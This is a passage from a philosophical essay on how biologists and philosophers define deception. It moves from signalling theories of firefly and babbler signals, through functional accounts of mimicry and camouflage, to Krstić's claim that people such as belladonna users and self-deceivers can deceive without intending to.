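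Fallis and Lewis require the benefit to come from a mechanism, such as selection, that reinforces sending the misleading signal. They use another imagined game to show that Skyrms's comparison doesn't guarantee this. One kind of female gets a payoff of 4 from a misleading signal and would have got nothing if the male had known what kind she was, so she benefits by Skyrms's test. But she could have got 12 by sending an uninformative signal, and females of her kind get 4.5 on average. Since the misleading signal yields less than that average, selection makes it rarer, and a female that still sends it may do so only by accident.

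The comparison can also exclude too much. Suppose a species has three kinds of female but only two signals, and neither signal would tell the male which kind a particular female is. She would get a payoff of 10 if he knew, but the misleading signal gets her 5 and the other gets her 2. Selection favours the misleading signal, although Skyrms's test implies that she loses by it.

The mistaken alarm fails this condition because nothing reinforces the error. It still fails if a rival happens to arrive in time for the caller to benefit, unless such gains make the calls more frequent. Kitui's alarm is harder to judge because he gained from it, but a few incidents don't show that selection or learning had reinforced the habit. The capuchins and drongos are safer examples because they give false alarms regularly enough that the results could have shaped the habit.

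### Exploiting a useful response

Birch thinks that excluding the Photuris female is a serious but not decisive fault in a definition of deception meant for biology. He locates the deception in the reason the receiver responds. A Photinus male flies down to a flash because doing so has benefited males when the flash came from a mate. Flying down to a predator has never benefited a male, so the Photuris female gets her meal from a response that exists because of encounters with mates.

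His definition has four conditions, which apply to a signal sent in some actual state:

- The signal elicits a certain behaviour in the receiver.
- It does so because the behaviour benefits receivers in some other state, which the signal makes more probable, and not because it benefits them in the actual one.
- The sender sends the signal as part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that can pass down the generations.
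- Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's behaviour in the actual state.

The Photuris female meets all four conditions. The Photinus female fails the second, since males come down to her flash because coming down to mates benefits them. Birch's test also excludes ambiguous signals that senders use because they have no better ones. Suppose a species has a single alarm for two predators, and running for cover helps against both. On Skyrms's definition, the call is misinformation whichever predator is there, because it raises the probability of the other one. But receivers run because running helps them in either case, so by Birch's test the caller does not exploit them.

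A vervet that calls after mistaking a bush for a leopard elicits a response that is beneficial only when there is a leopard, but its call does not meet the fourth condition. Selection has presumably maintained leopard alarm calls because of what happens when leopards are there, and fleeing from a bush does nothing to maintain them.

A mistaken alarm could, however, count as deceptive under Birch's conditions. Suppose that male vervets become jumpier when a rival is near and so mistake more bushes for leopards, and that selection has preserved this jumpiness because it drives rivals away. Each caller would believe he had seen a leopard, yet his alarm would meet all four conditions. Fallis and Lewis would have to agree, since the benefit would explain why such alarms persist. These theories exclude mistakes whose misleading effect does nothing to keep mistakes of that kind going. Whether the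 caller is mistaken makes no difference under these theories, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks Mele's sincerity about the keys settles his case.

Birch says he is defining a technical term. He thinks a definition in biology should help researchers find and group the right phenomena, and that it matters little whether it fits our intuitions about the ordinary word. If such a definition succeeds, it shows only that something other than intention can separate a lure from an accident.

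### White lies and costly lies

A different objection to the conditions about benefit and cost is that deceivers sometimes help the people they deceive. Birch says that if a student asks whether her essay is the worst in the class, you will probably tell her it isn't, even if it is. She then believes something false, but may be better off for it.

This is a strong objection to requiring a loss to the receiver. Fallis and Lewis add that such a loss does not explain why anyone sends a misleading signal, so it can't help to distinguish deception from accident. Skyrms himself thought the requirement didn't matter much. Biologists also use the word "deception" without measuring the receiver's loss. Frans de Waal reported that Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who had hurt his hand in a fight with a male called Nikkie, limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp discouraged Nikkie from attacking,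 Artiga and Paternotte say, that was clearly deception, although nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything by holding back.

The requirement that deception benefit the sender is harder to give up, because it was supposed to explain why the misleading was no accident. Artiga and Paternotte argue that deception doesn't require this benefit either, drawing on a study of white lies by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy. The study distinguishes lies that benefit both the liar and the hearer, lies that benefit only the liar, lies that benefit only the hearer, and lies that harm both, as when a gossip spreads a damaging rumour and loses her own reputation. Erat and Gneezy found that a "non-negligible fraction" of participants would tell a lie that cost them a little and helped others significantly.

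Fallis and Lewis reply that people typically mislead others because they benefit from it, and concede that a theory of costs and benefits may not capture the exceptions. For animals, they count benefits to the sender's genes, so a signal that harms the sender can still benefit it in this sense by helping its relatives. That doesn't cover someone who lies to a stranger for his sake, at a small cost to herself. The traditional definition counts her lie as deception because she means to mislead him.

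Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that deceives in any of these less selfish ways, so they made up examples. In one, a few monkeys become able to detect an elusive predator and warn the others with the alarm for a different predator. The others flee in a way that suits the wrong predator but is better than staying put, while the callers draw attention to themselves. In another, tiny organisms move dead ants to where cows will eat them, then help the cows digest their food. In a third, ants mark their own queen with an intruder's scent, at some risk to themselves, so that the workers kill her. Real fire ants do sometimes kill queens that lack a certain gene, but Artiga and Paternotte made up the scent marking.

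Invented cases can settle whether harmless or unselfish deception is a contradiction. They are less useful to biologists, who can reasonably ask why a definition should make room for animals that may not exist. Birch therefore offers a real example, the southern pied babbler, a bird that lives in family groups in the Kalahari. Adults give a "purr call" when they bring food to the nest, and by 14 days old, the chicks have learned to associate the call with food. Researchers found that hungry chicks respond to it more, and that playing extra purr calls at feeding time made chicks learn the association faster. Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr when they have no food, including in the minutes after an alarm call. The young birds move towards them and so away from the predator.

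The adults deceive the young under Birch's definition. A fledgling approaches because purring has meant food, and the adult uses this when there is actually danger. They don't deceive under Skyrms's definition, because the fledgling benefits from its mistake. A purring adult might attract the predator, but nobody has measured how purring affects the number of offspring these adults leave. If the adult is the fledgling's parent, it benefits biologically when the fledgling survives. Birch claims only that the deception is cooperative and that it may sometimes be altruistic.

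He suspects that such cases are rare because the sender has to know more than the receiver about both the state of the world and how the receiver should respond, and their interests have to be close enough for the sender to benefit from helping. Adults and their inexperienced young sometimes meet these conditions, but few other animals are likely to.

A defender of the benefit condition can accept the babbler case by counting help to relatives as a benefit to the sender. But the more kinds of advantage "benefit" includes, the closer the condition comes to requiring that selection has maintained the signal because it misleads. That is nearly what Artiga and Paternotte mean when they say that the signal's function is to mislead.

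## False eggs and stick insects: bodies that mislead by their look

A Photuris female misleads a male by flashing, and an adult babbler misleads its young by purring. Other organisms mislead just by how they look. Heliconius butterflies lay their eggs on passion flowers, which their caterpillars eat. A female tends to avoid a plant that already has eggs on it, because caterpillars that hatch early often eat the eggs around them. Some passion flowers grow small structures that look like eggs about to hatch. A butterfly that takes them for eggs lays her own elsewhere, so fewer caterpillars feed on the plant.

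A plant can't intend anything, so on the traditional definition it doesn't deceive the butterfly. The theories that biologists apply to fireflies may not cover the plant either, because they define deceptive signals, and it is doubtful that an egg-shaped bump is a signal.

### Signals and cues

Artiga and Paternotte deny that it is one. They rely partly on John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who define a signal as an act or structure that changes other organisms' behaviour, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response has also evolved. A cue also gives an organism information but did not evolve for that purpose. For example, some plants flower when the days get longer, but the longer days are a cue of spring rather than a signal.

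A real butterfly egg is presumably a cue, since it didn't evolve to inform other butterflies that the plant is occupied. The passion flower's false eggs copy this cue, but Artiga and Paternotte don't think that copying a cue turns it into a signal. They say much the same about a caterpillar whose rear end looks like a snake's face. A bird may wrongly infer that its prey is a predator, but it would be odd to call the rear end a signal.

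Maynard Smith and Harper's definition of a signal doesn't easily settle whether the false eggs are one. The false eggs evolved because they change butterflies' behaviour, and the butterflies' habit of avoiding eggs evolved too. Artiga and Paternotte could say that the habit evolved because of real eggs, so it isn't an evolved response to the plant. But a male firefly's response to flashes evolved because of real mates, so by that standard a Photuris female's flash wouldn't be a signal either. Artiga and Paternotte also point out that many theories require a sender and receiver to share some interest, but the firefly and her prey hardly share more interests than the plant and the butterfly do. It seems better to say that the firefly copies a signal and the plant copies a cue.

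Someone who wants to keep a theory based on signals can instead use the word "signal" more broadly. Fallis and Lewis treat twigs as "degenerate senders" whose interests never vary. On this view, an insect that looks like a twig copies the twig's signal, much as a Photuris female copies the signal of her prey's mate. This lets the theory use the mathematics of signalling games, but if a twig can be a sender, it seems that any visible object can be.

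### Crypsis and masquerade

National Geographic describes a stick insect on Barro Colorado Island in Panama whose outer covering looked like ridged bark, with false buds and leaf scars. A bird can see such an insect clearly and still leave it alone because it mistakes the insect for a twig. Biologists call this masquerade. The common sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, masquerades as seaweed.

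A flat-tailed gecko on a tree trunk avoids predators in another way, called crypsis or background matching. Its skin matches the bark so well that a bird may not notice anything there. The same animal can benefit from both methods, depending on where it sits and how closely the bird looks.

The difference matters because deceiving is supposed to involve a false belief, or whatever simpler creatures have instead. A bird that takes an insect for a twig is wrong about something, but one that overlooks a gecko may just lack information, like the newspaper reader who never learned of the earthquake. Philosophers disagree about whether lacking information is enough to count as being deceived.

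### What makes misleading a function

Artiga and Paternotte define a state as deceptive if and only if it has the function of causing misinformation and does cause it. By a "state" they mean anything from an insect's shape to a politician's remark. Under this definition, a stick insect that no animal ever sees does not deceive, because its shape has not caused any misinformation.

They take a thing's function to be the effect that explains why the thing exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. Natural selection explains why hearts exist, and a designer's intention explains why an artefact does. A screwdriver's function is to drive screws because somebody made it for that, even if nobody ever uses it.

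On this account, something can mislead without having the function of misleading, as a vervet's mistaken leopard alarm does. The stick insect's shape does have that function, because it exists as a result of birds taking the insect's ancestors for twigs. The definition therefore satisfies the Error Condition without mentioning intention, benefit or harm. Leaving out harm helps here, because a bird surrounded by other prey loses almost nothing by missing one stick insect. Most deceptive animals should still gain from deceiving, since selection usually favours a trait because it benefits its bearer.

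It isn't obvious, though, which effect of the insect's shape is its function. The shape leads a bird to take the insect for a twig, so the bird flies on, and the insect survives and breeds. All of these effects help to explain why the shape exists. If its function were only to keep the insect alive, misleading birds would just be the means. In a current dispute that Krstić cites, Fagerberg and Garson hold that proper functions are proximal, meaning a trait's most immediate effects, while Artiga, Schulte and Fresco reply that some are distal, or further along the chain. The functional theory of deception requires misleading to be at least one of the shape's functions. That seems reasonable, since nearly every useful trait helps an animal survive, and misleading birds is this shape's particular contribution.

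### The pebble, the mutant and its descendants

Suppose a bird pecks at a pebble that happens to look exactly like a beetle. It then flies past an insect that looks exactly like a twig because of a new mutation. The insect's parents looked nothing like twigs. Many thousands of generations later, another bird flies past one of the mutant's descendants, which also looks exactly like a twig. By now, the insects have this look because birds kept mistaking their ancestors for twigs.

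The resemblance is equally good in all three cases, and the birds see equally well. Yet on the functional definition, only the descendant deceives. The pebble, like the road mirage, would look the same if no animal had ever made a mistake about it. The mutant benefits from the bird's mistake, but it has its look because of a genetic accident, not because of that benefit. Artiga and Paternotte say it would be strange to grant that a signal has a meaning the moment it first appears, and that a trait likewise needs time before it can count as deceptive.

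This is hard to accept at first, because the mutant and its descendant might be physically identical. Birds leave both alone for the same reason, and both survive. Grim (2013), in *Mimicry, Signalling and Co-Evolution*, argues that receivers respond to stimuli whatever their origin, and that a definition of mimicry should reflect this. Grim is mainly denying that it matters whether a mimic and its model are related species, but the reasoning could apply to the mutant too. Font (2018), in *Mimicry, Camouflage and Perceptual Exploitation*, does include history, defining mimicry as a resemblance that evolved, or that selection maintains, because it benefits the mimic by causing a receiver to misidentify it.

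Many ordinary words depend on history in this way. A red patch of skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a lamp could produce one that no doctor could tell apart. On the traditional definition, deceiving depends on history too. The fake rabbit that Alyce planted to fool Evelyn might look exactly like the stone one she bought because she liked it. By the time Evelyn looks out of the window, Alyce may be asleep, and the only difference is how the rabbits came to be on the lawn. Anyone who thinks Alyce deceived Evelyn with the first rabbit but not the second can hardly object to a definition just because it depends on history.

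A critic could accept this and still doubt that the history of a species is the right kind of history. We care about Alyce's plan partly because we can blame her for it, and nobody blames a stick insect. The functional theorist has to rely on explanation instead. There is no general reason why a pebble should look like a beetle, or why a mutation should produce something like a twig, but there is a reason why the mutant's descendants look like twigs and why birds keep mistaking them for twigs. This shows that the distinction is worth drawing in biology, but not that "deceive" is the word for it, and a biologist could still intelligibly say that the mutant deceived the bird by luck.

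The theory is also vague about when deceiving begins. If a bird mistook the mutant for a twig and spared it, the mutant's daughter already has her look partly because it misled the bird. Artiga and Paternotte don't say how many such escapes are needed before the insects count as deceiving. This may not matter much, since new species have no sharp beginning either. Their functional view treats established mimics as the clearest deceivers, which is almost the reverse of Fallis and Lewis's original account, on which mimicry can stop being deceptive once it is established.

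Things made by people need no such waiting period. According to Science in Parliament's *The imitation game*, a team led by Tom Reader and Christopher Taylor at the University of Nottingham used life-size 3D-printed insects to study how harmless species escape predators by resembling dangerous ones. *How 3D-Printed Insects, Curious Birds and Clever Spiders*, an account of the project, reports that the models included unusually accurate mimics and hybrids of several species, which don't exist in nature. A printed fly has no ancestors, but somebody designed it to look like a wasp to predators. On the functional view, it could therefore deceive the first bird that saw it, while a living fly that acquired the same look by mutation could not.

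### Is there time for a function to form?

If a trait needs time to acquire a function, deceptive traits may never acquire one. Whenever birds become better at spotting stick insects, selection favours insects that are harder to spot, which in turn favours birds with sharper eyes. According to this objection, the arms race changes the insects' look before any version lasts long enough to acquire a function. Some deceptive traits also never spread to a whole population. Male scorpionflies court females by giving them an insect, and some males imitate females to get this gift from another male, then offer it to a real female. If every male only imitated females, there would be no gifts to collect.

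Artiga and Paternotte reply that a trait can be an adaptation without being universal or permanent. They adopt Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, on which a trait's function is what explains why selection has maintained it recently. Feathers kept animals warm before they helped any of them to fly, but flight can still be a function of a bird's feathers today. They admit that no principled way exists to say how recent the relevant history must be. They add that most traits would look unstable over a long enough period, so an objection based on instability would count against functions in general.

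The arms race may even help them. The insects' false buds might become more detailed over the generations, but at each stage selection favours the insects whose buds mislead the sharper-eyed birds, so the reason for having the look stays the same even as the look changes.

But relying on recent history has an odd consequence. Suppose all the predators on an island die out, and the stick insects keep their shape only because it does them no harm. After enough generations, misleading predators no longer explains why they have it. If a storm then brings in a bird that mistakes one of them for a twig, the theory implies that the insect misleads the bird but doesn't deceive it. A supporter of the theory has to accept this for the same reason they have to accept the verdict on the mutant.

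### Parasites that alter the brain

A stick insect gives a bird misleading evidence, and the bird draws the wrong conclusion from it. Some parasites affect their hosts more directly. Artiga and Paternotte mention flukes of the genus Microphallus, which infect amphipods, small animals related to shrimps. An infected amphipod swims at the surface instead of near the bottom, which makes it easier for a predator to catch. The parasite can then continue its life cycle inside the predator.

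Suppose the parasite does this by making the amphipod's nervous system register the surface as the bottom. The parasite then meets both conditions of the functional definition, because it causes misinformation and selection has favoured it for doing so. But it gives the amphipod no evidence of anything, just as Mahon's surgeon gives his patient none when he implants a belief. Artiga and Paternotte raise the problem in a note and say only that a full theory of deception might need to take it into account.

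Biologists may not know enough to say whether the amphipod is misinformed. The parasite might simply make it swim upwards, in which case the amphipod would be no more mistaken than if a current had moved it. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018) observe in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour* that research has made less progress on how parasites change behaviour than on why.

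Even if a parasite does misinform its host, it isn't settled whether deception requires misleading evidence. According to the abstract of a 2024 paper listed on PhilPeople, Krstić argues against using evidence to distinguish deception from manipulation. On the view he rejects, causing a false belief with misleading evidence is deception, but causing one by interfering with the victim's reasoning is only manipulation. If he is right, the lack of evidence doesn't by itself rule out that the parasite deceives.

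### Deception as a kind of mimicry

The functional definition also depends on what "misinformation" means, which Artiga and Paternotte at first left open. Birch, and later Fallis and Lewis, argued that the obvious answers fail. Defining it as false belief implies that a creature without beliefs can't be deceived. If it is instead a change of probabilities in the wrong direction, as in Skyrms's account, the functional definition counts too many cases as deception. For example, monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has tried one learns to avoid both. The sight of a monarch raises the probability that a viceroy is there, which is misinformation by Skyrms's test, but the monarch is hardly deceiving anybody.

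Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, argue that deception requires a false representational state, an inner state that misrepresents something. They treat deception as a kind of mimicry, reversing the usual view. On their account, a trait mimics a model if its function is to put a receiver in the same representational state as the model would, by partly copying the model. The mimicry is deceptive if the trait's function is to produce a false state. The stick insect deceives because its shape has the function of making birds register a twig where there is none. Monarch and viceroy butterflies mimic each other without deceiving, because their resemblance at most hides which of them is present.

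An inner state can be false without being a belief. On one simple theory that Artiga and Paternotte mention, a butterfly's inner state represents an egg if its function is to occur when there is an egg. The plant's false eggs have the function of setting off that state when there isn't one. Bacteria communicate, but they may lack even such simple states. Artiga and Paternotte reply that bacteria may have some minimal form of cognition, and that if they have none, they only seem to deceive.

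Whether the viceroy counts as a deceiver depends on what a bird represents when it sees one. If the bird's mental state means "monarch", the state is false, and the viceroy looks more like a deceiver. If it means "bad to eat", the state is true. Biologists can test which insects a bird avoids, but a bird would avoid the viceroy in either case.

Under the revised definition, keeping someone from learning a truth is no longer enough for deception. If a bird already registers that there is no prey on a tree trunk, a gecko that matches the bark keeps the bird in that false state and may deceive it. If the bird has no such state, the gecko only hides. Artiga and Paternotte think this matters little, but it means that studying the gecko alone can't show whether it deceives.

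Requiring deceptive animals to copy a model may exclude too much. Some animals have bold patterns that make predators misjudge how fast they are moving or where their edges are. In their earlier paper, Artiga and Paternotte counted these patterns as camouflage that misinforms, and so as deceptive. But such a pattern needn't copy anything, and in the later paper they say colouring that breaks up an animal's outline isn't mimicry. If all deception is mimicry, a pattern that evolved to make predators misjudge speed doesn't deceive them unless it copies something.

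They could try to find a model for it, since they use "model" very loosely. The caterpillar of the moth Hemeroplanes triptolemus looks like a snake but not like any particular species of snake, so it copies a type that no actual animal belongs to. A liar who says something nobody has said before likewise copies what an honest speaker would have said. But requiring a model rules out fewer cases the more freely one can invent models, because almost anything that causes a false state resembles something that would have caused a true one. The requirement would probably still exclude a parasite that rewires its host's brain, unless the parasite does it by releasing a copy of one of the host's own chemicals.

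Krstić (2023), in *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception*, also thinks that deceivers needn't send signals. He argues that theories of deceptive signalling can't explain cases without a signal, but that the functional theory and his own theory, that deception is a kind of manipulation, both can. He prefers the functional theory for now because nobody has satisfactorily defined manipulation. That advantage is provisional, since a good definition might cover both the stick insect and the parasite. His case against signalling theories is also weaker if one is willing to call a twig a sender.

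## Belladonna and the hopeful suitor: people who mislead without knowing it

A stick insect can't know that its shape misleads birds. People usually know roughly how others will interpret their looks and behaviour, so the traditional definition fits them better than it fits insects. But Krstić argues that people sometimes get what they want by misleading others without realising that this is how they get it. If he is right, a person can deceive in much the same way as a stick insect does, and the traditional definition is too narrow even for human beings.

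### The snake that plays dead

When a predator threatens a western hognose snake, the snake first acts aggressively. If that fails, it writhes as if in convulsions, rolls onto its back and thrashes its head from side to side with its mouth open and its tongue hanging out. The predator takes it for dead and leaves.

Krstić says that when a snake plays dead, the function of its behaviour is to mislead the predator, and the predator's departure is a result. Similarly, he thinks the heart's function is only to beat, and that blood circulates as a result. The predator's departure explains why the snake plays dead, but playing dead is deceptive because its function is to mislead.

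He generalises from the snake to any behaviour or trait. In his account, there is deception when a behaviour meets these conditions in a given context:

1. It has a certain result, such as making predators leave.
2. It produces that result by misleading.
3. Its function is to mislead.
4. It helps to mislead someone, at least partly because it has that function.

A behaviour deceives when it has the function of misleading (3) and misleads someone because of that function (4). Krstić includes the conditions about the result (1 and 2) to make animals easier to compare with people, but a behaviour can deceive without meeting them. Suppose a swindler writes that your distant uncle has left you a fortune, and asks for ten dollars to transfer it. If you believe him but don't have ten dollars, he has deceived you even though he gains nothing. If you see through him but send the money out of pity,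 he hasn't deceived you. The snake also deceives a passing deer that takes it for dead, although snakes didn't evolve the habit because of deer.

The function of a behaviour also depends on its context, since an actor who plays dead on stage isn't trying to fool anybody. Shakespeare's Juliet feigns death to escape her family, and Romeo believes she has died because the message explaining her plan never reaches him. Krstić says that she deceives Romeo without intending to, because her feigned death was supposed to make anyone who saw her believe she was dead, and it did. But an actress rehearsing the part only misleads a passer-by who takes her for a corpse.

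It is hard to call Romeo's error a mere coincidence. But Juliet meant to mislead her family, and a defender of the traditional definition can say that her plan misled someone she hadn't meant it to, much as poison meant for one guest may kill another. To show that people can deceive without any intention to mislead, we need an example of someone who doesn't mean to mislead anybody.

### Belladonna, make-up and the job interview

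Belladonna, or deadly nightshade, is a poisonous plant whose Italian name means "beautiful lady". In Renaissance Venice, some women used an extract of it to widen their pupils, because dark, lustrous eyes were considered most beautiful. People's pupils also widen when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating. Krstić thinks the women's wide pupils gave others a false and unconscious impression that the women were aroused, and that this impression, not just fashion, made them look more beautiful.

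The women couldn't have known this, he says, because the research came centuries later. They thought large pupils were beautiful in themselves, as someone might think of blue eyes, so they intended to look attractive but not to mislead. The predatory firefly is similar. She flashes because food comes down when she does, and she has no idea that her prey takes her for a mate. Krstić also adapts Davidson's light switch example, comparing the women to someone who knows that flipping the switch will light up the room but doesn't know that there is a lamp in between.

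He calls behaviour deceptive if its function is to mislead, and a person deceitful if she intends to mislead. The swindler is both, because his intention gives his letter its function. The Venetian women, like the firefly, were deceptive but not deceitful. Jennifer Lackey had earlier used the same two words to distinguish intentionally causing a false belief from intentionally concealing information. Both require intention, so on her usage the women were neither.

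Krstić extends the argument to more familiar cases. Some people apply make-up so subtly that they don't seem to be wearing any. A middle-aged television host might do this because he thinks his profession demands a fresh face, without considering that viewers will take him for a younger man. In another example, advisers tell candidates for academic posts not to "be themselves" at interviews but to present a calm, experienced professional. According to a figure Krstić cites, only 3.5 per cent of people with doctorates get a position in academia, so the competition strongly favours candidates who can do this.

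| Behaviour | Result | Supposed false belief |
|---|---|---|
| A snake plays dead | Predators leave | The snake is dead |
| A woman widens her pupils | She looks more attractive | She is aroused |
| A television host wears subtle make-up | Viewers like his looks | He is younger than he is |
| A candidate follows the advice | The committee hires her | She is confident and experienced |

Krstić says that most of these candidates don't realise they are acting deceptively. That is doubtful in the clearest cases. If a candidate pretends to be patient, she wants the committee to believe she is, because that belief will get her the job. She intends to mislead just as the swindler does, even if she calls it professionalism. If she has only learned to sit up straight and answer briefly, as she has learned to wear a suit, she may not intend to mislead anyone. But the committee knows that candidates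 prepare, so it may not form any false belief either.

He anticipates the objection that everyone treats an interview as a performance. He replies that judges assess a figure skater's performance itself, whereas a committee wants to know what the candidate will be like after the interview. This answers the objection as far as patience is concerned, but it doesn't show that the candidate is unaware of what she is doing.

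The television host raises the same problem. He can want to look younger without concluding that he is misleading people about his age, and after twenty years of make-up he may never think about it. But it is hard to care how you look to viewers without having some idea of what they will conclude. Some viewers won't conclude anything about his age because they know about television make-up, just as the passenger in the car knew about mirages.

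People feel tricked when they learn that a fresh complexion came from makeup, but this may be because they assume that the wearer meant to fool them. They may also feel that way simply because they were wrong, as a driver can feel foolish after mistaking a mirage for water.

In these modern examples, the more obvious the false belief is, the harder it is to believe that the person didn't intend it. Belladonna is a better example for Krstić because the Venetian women couldn't have known about the research, but it is hard to show that anybody believed anything false.

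### A false belief or only a preference

A man may find a woman's wide pupils beautiful without thinking that she desires him. If so, she has not misled him, and the use of belladonna does not meet the condition that someone ends up misled.

Much of the relevant research is about which pupil sizes people find attractive. In 1965, Eckhard Hess reported that men found drawings of women's faces more attractive when the pupils were larger. Later studies gave conflicting results about whether women also prefer larger pupils in men. Tombs and Irwin Silverman tried to explain the conflict in *Pupillometry* (2004). They predicted that men would be most attracted to large pupils in women, and women to medium-sized pupils in men, and their results matched.

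Their explanation, as York University summarised it in a news article, was that a man's reproductive success depends mainly on access to willing and fertile women, so natural selection has made men respond readily to signs of female arousal. A woman risks pregnancy and has more reason to be cautious, so a moderately interested man suits her better. This may explain why men came to like large pupils, but not what a man believes when he sees them. Similarly, people probably like sweet things because sweetness used to be a sign of nourishing food, but someone who enjoys a diet drink isn't necessarily misled about its calories, and may have chosen it because it has none.

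*A Sexual selection approach to women's pupil size preferences* (2006) gives some support to the idea that viewers treat large pupils as a sign of interest. The study tested which of three pupil sizes women found most attractive in altered pictures of men. Women who were more open to casual sex preferred larger pupils than other women did. We would expect this if the women were responding to apparent desire, which some would welcome more than others. But this study too measured preferences, and a woman's preference can vary with her attitudes even if she forms no belief about the man in the picture.

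In *The Eyes Have It*, Rieger and Savin-Williams (2012) used an infrared tracker to measure the pupils of 165 men and 160 women as they watched thirty-second erotic videos, each of a single man or woman. They also showed landscape films for comparison. In general, people's pupils widened for the sex they said they were attracted to. Among women, though, those who called themselves heterosexual were the most likely to show a marked response to both sexes.

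Krstić cites this experiment to support the claim that men and lesbian women are most attracted to large pupils in women. It didn't test that claim, because none of the 325 participants judged anybody's pupils. It does show that wide pupils can accompany sexual interest, so viewers would have a cue to notice. It doesn't show whether they notice it or whether it makes a face look beautiful.

Wide pupils may not be a very precise sign of desire. *Sex-specific but not sexually explicit* (Attard-Johnson and Bindemann, 2017) found that heterosexual viewers' pupils widened for people of the opposite sex, but by similar amounts whether those people were naked or dressed. PsyPost reported on a study of 109 women whose ratings of men's faces did not correspond to changes in their own pupils. Pupils also widen in dim light and tend to get smaller with age, so belladonna might have made a woman look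 younger and misled people about her age rather than her desires.

The most relevant paper Krstić cites is probably a 2016 one by Lick, Cortland and Johnson, which treats wide pupils as a visible cue to other people's sexual interest. If viewers use this cue, artificially widened pupils could well give them a false impression. Researchers would still have to show that this impression is what makes the face more attractive. They could widen the pupils in photographs and have viewers rate how attractive the woman is and how interested she seems. If the wider pupils raised the attractiveness ratings even among viewers who saw no added interest, the preference would seem not to depend on a conscious impression.

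An unconscious impression is harder to rule out. Krstić counts a person as misled if something puts him in a false representational state, the kind of inner state that Artiga and Paternotte attribute to birds and butterflies. A man's visual system might register "interested" even if he would say that she is obviously bored. But if this is enough for deception, the diet drink may deceive too, since its sweetener triggers a response that presumably evolved to detect sugar. A supporter of the functional view could accept that, though it is some way from the idea of causing someone to believe something false.

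### Did women use belladonna because it misled?

Even if wide pupils did give a false impression, the functional theory also requires that this effect explain why women used the extract. Natural selection can't have favoured the use of eye drops in a few generations of Venetians, but Krstić allows for other, similar processes. A woman might keep using the drops because people pay her more attention when she does, and her friends might copy her because they notice the attention. If the attention depends on a false impression, misleading people helps explain why the practice lasted, even though none of the women knew they were doing it.

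But women might also have copied each other because a rich or well-born woman used belladonna. Fashions such as ruffs and high heels can spread without misleading anyone. To tell these explanations apart, we would want to know whether women who used belladonna got more attention than those who didn't, and whether women gave it up when the attention stopped. Krstić suggests why men might like large pupils, but he gives no such evidence about Venice.

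His own theory of functions, which holds that a thing's function is its nearest selected effect, adds a difficulty. The nearest effect of belladonna is to widen the pupils, which makes the eyes look dark and lustrous before it gives anyone a false impression. By the same reasoning, the function of the snake's behaviour would be to make the snake look dead, and the predator's error would come later.

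He could answer that the behaviour we are explaining is the display of wide pupils, whose first effect is on the person who sees them. Then the function depends on how we describe the behaviour, since "putting drops in one's eyes" would give a different answer. It would be safer to accept, as some philosophers do, that a function can be a later effect in the causal chain. Misleading could then be one of several functions of belladonna, provided it helps to explain why women kept using it.

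### The charge of circularity

Krstić raises the objection that his argument is circular, because it uses belladonna to support the functional theory and the functional theory to show that belladonna was deceptive. He replies that the case also counts as deception under theories of animal deception that don't rely on functions. The women meet Skyrms's standard because they sent a false signal and systematically benefited from it, and they meet Birch's because they exploited a response that benefits people in some other situation.

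He also points to animals that, like the Venetian women, exaggerate what they really have. Some have markings that make their horns look larger, and some have ears placed so that they seem to have extra horns. The predatory firefly, by contrast, pretends to be another animal.

This reply answers the charge of circularity, since the verdict no longer rests on one theory. But Skyrms's theory and Birch's both depend on the same doubtful assumption, that the wide pupils made something false seem more likely. In applying Birch's theory, Krstić describes the false possibility as one in which the woman is more attractive. That can't be right, because if people found her more attractive with wide pupils, she was more attractive. The falsehood has to be that she was aroused.

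A defender of the traditional definition can also reply that biologists only borrowed the word "deceive", so theories made for fireflies need not apply to people. Krstić would answer that a single theory for both is simpler. It is, but that counts in its favour only if the women and the fireflies were doing the same thing.

### Sid and Roz

In the belladonna case, the deceiver doesn't know that she is misleading others. Krstić thinks that something similar happens when people deceive themselves. In his main example, which comes from Mele, Sid is very fond of Roz, a college classmate, and wants her to love him. She refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Sid takes her refusals as evidence that she loves him, deciding that she is playing hard to get to make him keep pursuing her and prove how much he loves her.

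It is natural to say that Sid is deceiving himself. On the traditional definition, that would mean he intentionally makes himself believe that Roz loves him while believing that she doesn't. This leads to what philosophers call the static and dynamic paradoxes of self-deception.

In the static paradox, Sid would have to believe as the deceiver that Roz doesn't love him, and as the victim that she does. People often have contradictory beliefs without noticing, but Sid would have to give himself one belief precisely because he thinks it false. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, points out that he should then be able to judge that he currently believes both things, and that such a judgement makes no sense.

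The dynamic paradox is about how Sid could succeed in deceiving himself. Deceivers normally have to hide their plans from their victims, because nobody believes what they know is a lie. Sid would be his own victim, so he would have to be unaware of the same plan he needs to know about to carry it out.

Donald Davidson and others tried to solve these problems by dividing the mind into parts, one of which misleads another. Krstić objects that if one part of the mind deceives another, the person is no longer deceiving himself. Roy Sorensen and José Luis Bermúdez instead divided the person over time. A man who wants to miss a boring meeting can write the wrong time in his diary, forget that he did so and later believe what he reads. This is intentional and involves no contradiction, but it isn't much like Sid's case, because Sid misleads himself about Roz as she speaks to him.

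Wehofsits doubts that the dynamic paradox is a real paradox. In her view, an open plan to deceive oneself is psychologically unlikely to succeed, but it isn't contradictory. She cites Pascal's advice that people who can't believe in God should act as if they did, in the hope that belief will follow. A person could follow this advice and know all along why he was doing so. But she agrees that most self-deception doesn't work like this.

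### Biased by a wish

Mele's solution is to drop the requirement of intention. Sid wants Roz to love him, and his desire leads him to see evidence as favourable when he would otherwise see it as unfavourable. Mele draws on a theory that people testing everyday beliefs take most care to avoid the error that would be worse for them. If Sid dreads giving up on Roz when she really loves him, he will need a lot of evidence to conclude that she doesn't, and very little to conclude that she does. He never needs to believe that she doesn't love him or plan to hide it from himself.

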